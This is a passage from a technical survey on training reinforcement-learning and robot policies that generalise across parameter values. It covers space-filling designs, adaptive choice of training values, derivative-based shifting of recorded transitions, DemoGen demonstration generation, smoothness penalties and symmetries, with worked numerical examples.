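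Finding the smallest possible fill distance is computationally hard in general. A simple alternative is to keep adding the candidate farthest from the existing points, which gives a fill distance at most twice the smallest possible, measured over the candidates. Nogales Gómez and colleagues propose a method that uses distances from points throughout the space. In their tests on cubes, it always achieved a smaller fill distance than low-discrepancy sequences.

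Every design needs more training settings as parameters are added if the fill distance is to stay the same. Suppose each parameter runs from 0 to 1 and the developer wants a fill distance of 0.1. In d dimensions, a grid with k values per parameter, each in the middle of a cell, has a fill distance of √d/(2k). The last column gives a lower limit on the number of settings for any design. This limit follows from volume, because balls of radius 0.1 around the training settings must together cover the cube.

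| Parameters | Settings in an even grid | Lower limit for any design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 64 | 32 |
| 3 | 729 | 239 |
| 5 | 248,832 | about 19,000 |
| 7 | about 105 million | about 2.1 million |

*Latin Hypercubes and Space-filling Designs* (2022) calls covering a whole high-dimensional space well with few points "a very ambitious, if not hopeless, undertaking". It recommends designs that cover small groups of parameters well. These designs should work if performance depends mostly on one or two parameters at a time, but they can miss a failure that requires a particular combination of three.

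Fewer samples can be enough when the function is smooth. Deng and colleagues cite a theorem about *Gaussian processes*, statistical models that predict a function from samples and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. Under the theorem, the largest error is at most a constant times hᵖ, where h is the fill distance and p is higher for smoother functions. With p = 3, halving h cuts the bound by a factor of eight. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, and it gives no useful bound for a function that jumps.

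### Choosing the next value from earlier results

Even spacing can waste training runs if policies learn better at some values than at others. Cho and colleagues try to avoid this with *model-based transfer learning*, their own method in the comparison described earlier. It trains one policy per chosen value and assumes that each policy's return falls in a straight line with distance from its training value. The method works as follows:

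1. Train a few policies to start with, each at the value where performance is worst so far.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the return that each policy earned at its own training value. This gives a predicted return μ(c) and an uncertainty σ(c) for a policy trained at any other value c.
3. For each c, estimate how much a new policy would improve on the existing ones across the range:

a(c) = mean over c′ of max( 0, μ(c) + kσ(c) − θ|c − c′| − B(c′) )

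4. Train at the value with the largest a(c), test the new policy at every value of interest, and repeat from step 2.

B(c′) is the best return so far at c′, θ is the slope of the straight line, and k sets how strongly the method favours uncertain values.

Suppose the range is 0 to 1 and the slope is 1. A policy trained at 0.5 earns 0.9 there, and its return follows the straight line elsewhere. The model predicts with certainty that a policy trained at any other value would also earn 0.9 at its own training value. Then a(c) is largest at about 0.17 and 0.83, where a new policy would raise the average return by 0.083, compared with 0.063 at either end of the range. Training at both of these values gives policies at 0.17, 0.5 and 0.83, the three-value grid with the smallest fill distance. So if policies learn equally well at every value, the method spaces them evenly.

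This may be why the method improves so little on simpler ways of choosing training values. On ten traffic problems, such as traffic-light control, 15 policies trained at values chosen by the method averaged 0.767, against 0.759 for 15 random values. On one highway ramp problem, random values did better, at 0.66 against 0.63. Training a separate policy for every value averaged 0.678, and a single parameter-conditioned policy averaged 0.606. Most of the improvement over these two baselines therefore comes from training several policies and reusing the best. The paper's claim of up to 43 times better sample efficiency is relative to the same two baselines, not to random selection.

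The straight-line assumption is wrong in the two-route task, where a policy trained at 0.5 earns 1 up to 0.55 and nothing beyond it. But the method tests each new policy at all 40 to 100 values of interest, so it would detect the drop and could choose its next training value accordingly. A poor model mainly wastes training runs, although the tests can still miss failures between the tested values. Cho and colleagues designed the method for one parameter only. They prove that its average loss per choice shrinks towards zero as it makes more choices, assuming that training at a given value always produces the same result. Their experiments stop at 15 choices.

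Active Dynamics Preference instead trains one policy and changes how often each part of the range appears. In each round, it does the following:

1. It draws candidate settings from the full range and from a small store of recently used settings.
2. For each candidate's bin, it looks up the average size of the agent's errors in predicting future reward, and how often training has used that bin.
3. It selects candidates with large errors and few visits. It chooses between two weightings of these scores, favouring the one that has more often led to better results in a set of validation environments.
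4. It trains the policy on the selected settings and updates both scores.

The first score is based on the reasoning that an agent that fails completely earns low but predictable returns, so large prediction errors should mark settings at the edge of its ability, where practice helps most. But a setting where the agent reliably picks the wrong route also scores low, even if switching routes would fix the problem. Only the visit count would bring training back to that setting.

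Xu and colleagues compared their method with uniform sampling and with EPOpt, which concentrates on the settings where the policy does worst. With seven parameters varying, EPOpt did better than their method on the hopper (1038 against 956) but worse on the other three robots, including the half-cheetah (2167 against 3093). In a test on one walking robot, dividing a range of 0.4 into four bins worked worse than using narrower bins. A bin that is too wide combines settings where the policy performs differently, so its scores describe none of them well.

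Both methods mainly address differences in difficulty. They can direct training towards a gap that shows up in their scores, but they can't give the agent experience of values it never trains on.

### Shifting recorded transitions

*Context sample enhancement*, the method that Chapman and colleagues propose, estimates that missing experience from known physics. Suppose an agent takes action a in state s, and the next state is s′ = f(s, a, c). The agent also receives a reward r = R(s, a, s′, c). If the parameter had been c + Δc instead, a first-order approximation gives

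new s′ = s′ + (∂f/∂c) Δc

new r = r + (∂R/∂c) Δc + (∂R/∂s′)(∂f/∂c) Δc

The second term in the reward covers the reward's direct dependence on the parameter. The third covers the change in the next state, which can also affect the reward.

For example, suppose a box slides at 2 metres per second on a floor with friction 0.6. In 0.1 seconds, it slows by 0.6 × 9.8 × 0.1 = 0.588 metres per second, to 1.412. The derivative of its new speed with respect to friction is −0.98, so for friction of 0.4 the method adds −0.98 × −0.2 = 0.196 and gets 1.608. This is exact because the new speed depends linearly on friction. If the reward is the new speed, the reward also rises by 0.196.

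When the dependence is curved, the approximation leaves an error. Gravity changes a pendulum's angular speed in proportion to 1/length. If the change in one step is 0.49 at a length of 1 metre, the method predicts 0.441 at 1.1 metres and 0.392 at 1.2 metres. The correct values are 0.445 and 0.408, so doubling the distance almost quadruples the error, from 0.0045 to 0.0163. In general, the error in one component of the next state is at most M(Δc)²/2, where M is the largest second derivative. The stability theorem described earlier uses these one-step errors to limit the error in long-run return, so that limit also grows with the square of the distance.

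This makes the method well suited to gaps between training values. If the training values are s apart, the method never has to shift a transition by more than s/2, so halving the spacing cuts the largest error to about a quarter. Reusing the nearest recorded transition without the correction would only halve the largest error.

The agent stores transitions from its real training values. When it samples a training batch, it shifts each transition by a random Δc within a set radius and adds the same Δc to the parameter in its input. The shifted transitions require no extra simulation.

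Chapman and colleagues compared this with ordinary training at one value and with local domain randomisation, which runs real simulations at values near the original one. They treat the latter as an idealised benchmark because its data is exact. They trained ten policies per method in each environment:

- In a simple task of moving in a given direction, context sample enhancement did about as well as domain randomisation and much better than ordinary training.
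- In a pendulum task with varying gravity and target torque, both methods beat ordinary training. For target torques above 0.6, context sample enhancement did much better than domain randomisation.
- A simulated cheetah had to run at a given speed. For target speeds between 0 and 2, both methods did nearly as well as at the training speed. Above 2.6, ordinary training was best, though context sample enhancement still beat domain randomisation.
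- When a simulated ant had to run in a given direction, the two methods did about equally well for most directions, but context sample enhancement did worse over part of the range.

These results show that approximate data can be as useful as exact data near a training value. However, the cheetah and ant tasks vary only the reward, so they don't test whether the method can predict altered physics for a complicated robot. None of the experiments tests a gap between two training values, because they all move outwards from a single one.

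The method requires deterministic transitions, a parameter the agent can observe, and derivatives that are often unknown outside a simulator. Contact can also make a derivative misleading. If a push is slightly too weak to move a box at friction 0.6, a small change in friction makes no difference, so the derivative is zero. The method would then predict that the box also stays still at 0.4, where it would slide.

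Derivatives can also adjust a trained policy directly. Shi, Shishika and Wang (2026), in *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity*, consider an agent whose opponent's behaviour depends on a parameter κ. Let θ be the policy's weights and J(θ, κ) its return. At the best weights, the derivative of J with respect to θ is zero, and it has to stay zero as κ changes. This gives

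new θ = θ − H⁻¹M Δκ

where H is the second derivative of J with respect to θ, and M is its mixed derivative with respect to θ and κ. If J = −(θ − κ²)², the best weight at κ = 1 is 1. For κ = 1.1, the formula gives 1.2, close to the correct 1.21.

For a neural network, these derivatives take a lot of computation because each decision affects all later ones. Shi and colleagues reduce this by following the effects for only a limited number of steps. In a pursuit game, the adjusted policy did better against a changed opponent than the original policy, even before further training. The formula follows one locally best policy as it changes gradually, so it can't find a completely different strategy that becomes better at the new value.

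### Generating demonstrations

A robot that learns from camera data usually has no formula for how its observations change with an object's position. But if a cup moves 10 cm to the left, the robot can often grasp it with the same movement 10 cm further left. DemoGen, which Xue and colleagues developed, uses this to turn one human demonstration into many:

1. It records the robot's movements along with a cloud of 3D points from a depth camera, then separates the points belonging to each object.
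2. It divides the demonstration into "skill" segments, where the hand is close to an object, and "motion" segments, where the hand travels between objects.
3. For a new object position, it shifts or rotates each skill segment with the object and leaves the finger movements unchanged. It then plans new motion segments to connect them.
4. It edits the point clouds to match, moving the points for the object and the robot's hand.

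DemoGen generates a demonstration in about 0.01 seconds. Xue and colleagues estimate that an earlier method, which carries out the generated movements on a real robot, would take 84 hours to produce a whole set, compared with 22 seconds for DemoGen.

Success rates on the eight real tasks, which averaged 74.6% as reported earlier, ranged from 40% for pouring water from a kettle into a coffee filter to 91% for putting a banana in a basket. If the test positions form a square grid, the 1.5 cm shifts around them reduce the fill distance only from 10.6 cm to 8.5 cm, so most of the table remains uncovered.

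The simulated tests are more informative about new positions, because the generated demonstrations covered an area slightly larger than the test area. Over eight tasks, policies trained on demonstrations generated from a single original succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 68% for policies trained on ten separate originals and 91% for those trained on 25.

Generating more demonstrations eventually stops helping. A single camera records only one side of an object, and moving the recorded points doesn't reveal what the camera would see from the new angle. The mismatch between the generated and real views grows the farther the points are moved, and on the real robots success was highest near the original position. Adding demonstrations to an area that was already well covered didn't help much. The method also depends on separating objects cleanly in the point cloud, which is difficult in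 a cluttered scene.

### Smoothness penalties

If the problem is that a network changes too much between training values, a developer can penalise steep slopes. For a network g, the training objective becomes

training error + λ × mean of (∂g/∂c)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty needs no correct answers, so it can cover values throughout the range, including those off the grid.

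Adding λ times the output's mean squared slope in c to the training loss penalises a large L_g, the part of the error bound that low training error doesn't control. In an earlier example, adding 10 sin(4πc) to a network's output left the error at zero on a five-value grid. If the correct function is sin(2πc), this addition raises the mean squared slope from about 20 to about 7,900. With λ = 0.001, the penalty rises from 0.02 to 7.9, which strongly pushes training towards removing the unwanted wave.

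A smoothness penalty only discourages change, so it can't detect variation that the samples miss. With the sine wave sampled at 0, 0.5 and 1, it favours the flat line. Context sample enhancement instead gives the network examples of how the output should change.

Smoothing also blurs a switch that should be sharp. In the two-route task, suppose a policy is trained across the whole range, and its probability of taking the risky route falls linearly from 1 to 0 over a band of width w centred on 0.55. This lowers the average return by w/8, while the smoothing penalty is λ/w. The sum of the loss in return and the penalty is smallest when w = √(8λ). With λ = 0.01, the band runs from about 0.41 to 0.69 and the average loss in return is 0.035. Reducing λ a hundredfold makes both the band and this loss ten times smaller, but the weaker penalty also does less to prevent unwanted variation elsewhere.

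If the reward for the risky route is 1 − c, so that the two routes are about equally good near the switch, a band of the same width around 0.4 reduces the reward by only about 0.003. A penalty is safest when the right output shouldn't change. The penalty that made CartPole agents respond the same way to every colour, for example, suppressed no correct changes, because colour doesn't affect the right action.

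### Built-in symmetries

A symmetry is a change to the input that has a known effect on the correct output. The correct function is *invariant* if the output should stay the same, like the finger movements in DemoGen, and *equivariant* if the output should change in a matching way, like the arm movements that shift with the object. DemoGen teaches these relationships through examples, but a developer can also build them into a network so that they hold exactly.

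One way to shrink the gaps is to choose inputs that remove irrelevant differences. A network that receives the button's position relative to the robot's hand, and outputs a relative movement, gives the same response for a given offset wherever the two are on the table. Similarly, the large pretrained policy could work at new table heights once it stopped using its pose readings.

Physics sometimes provides less obvious symmetries. A box launched at speed v slides a distance D before friction c stops it, and the required speed is

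v = √(2 × 9.8 × c × D)

The launch speed depends only on c × D, the friction coefficient times the distance. Sliding a box 3 metres at friction 0.4 takes the same launch speed as sliding it 2 metres at friction 0.6, about 4.85 metres per second. If a network receives c × D as its input, training at 0.6 with varied distances also prepares it for 0.4. This closes the gap in friction without adding a training value, but only if the formula holds for the real floor.

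Another way is to combine the network's outputs for transformed copies of the input. An image classifier can average its category scores over four copies of a picture, each turned by a further 90°. The average is the same for all four orientations, but it may differ at 45°. A symmetry that covers only certain steps therefore leaves gaps between them. Convolutional networks have a similar problem with small shifts, and anti-aliasing only partly corrects it.

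Symmetries can also fail in practice. When Xue and colleagues checked which positions their robot could reach, they found that it could pick up plasticine in a corner near the robot, where its wrist could be vertical, but couldn't grasp a kettle there, because that required a horizontal wrist. A policy that shifted a successful kettle grasp to that corner would fail. More data can't correct a symmetry that a network enforces exactly. For example, a classifier whose output never changes when a picture turns by 180° can't learn to tell a 6 from a 9 if the 9 is drawn as an upside-down 6.
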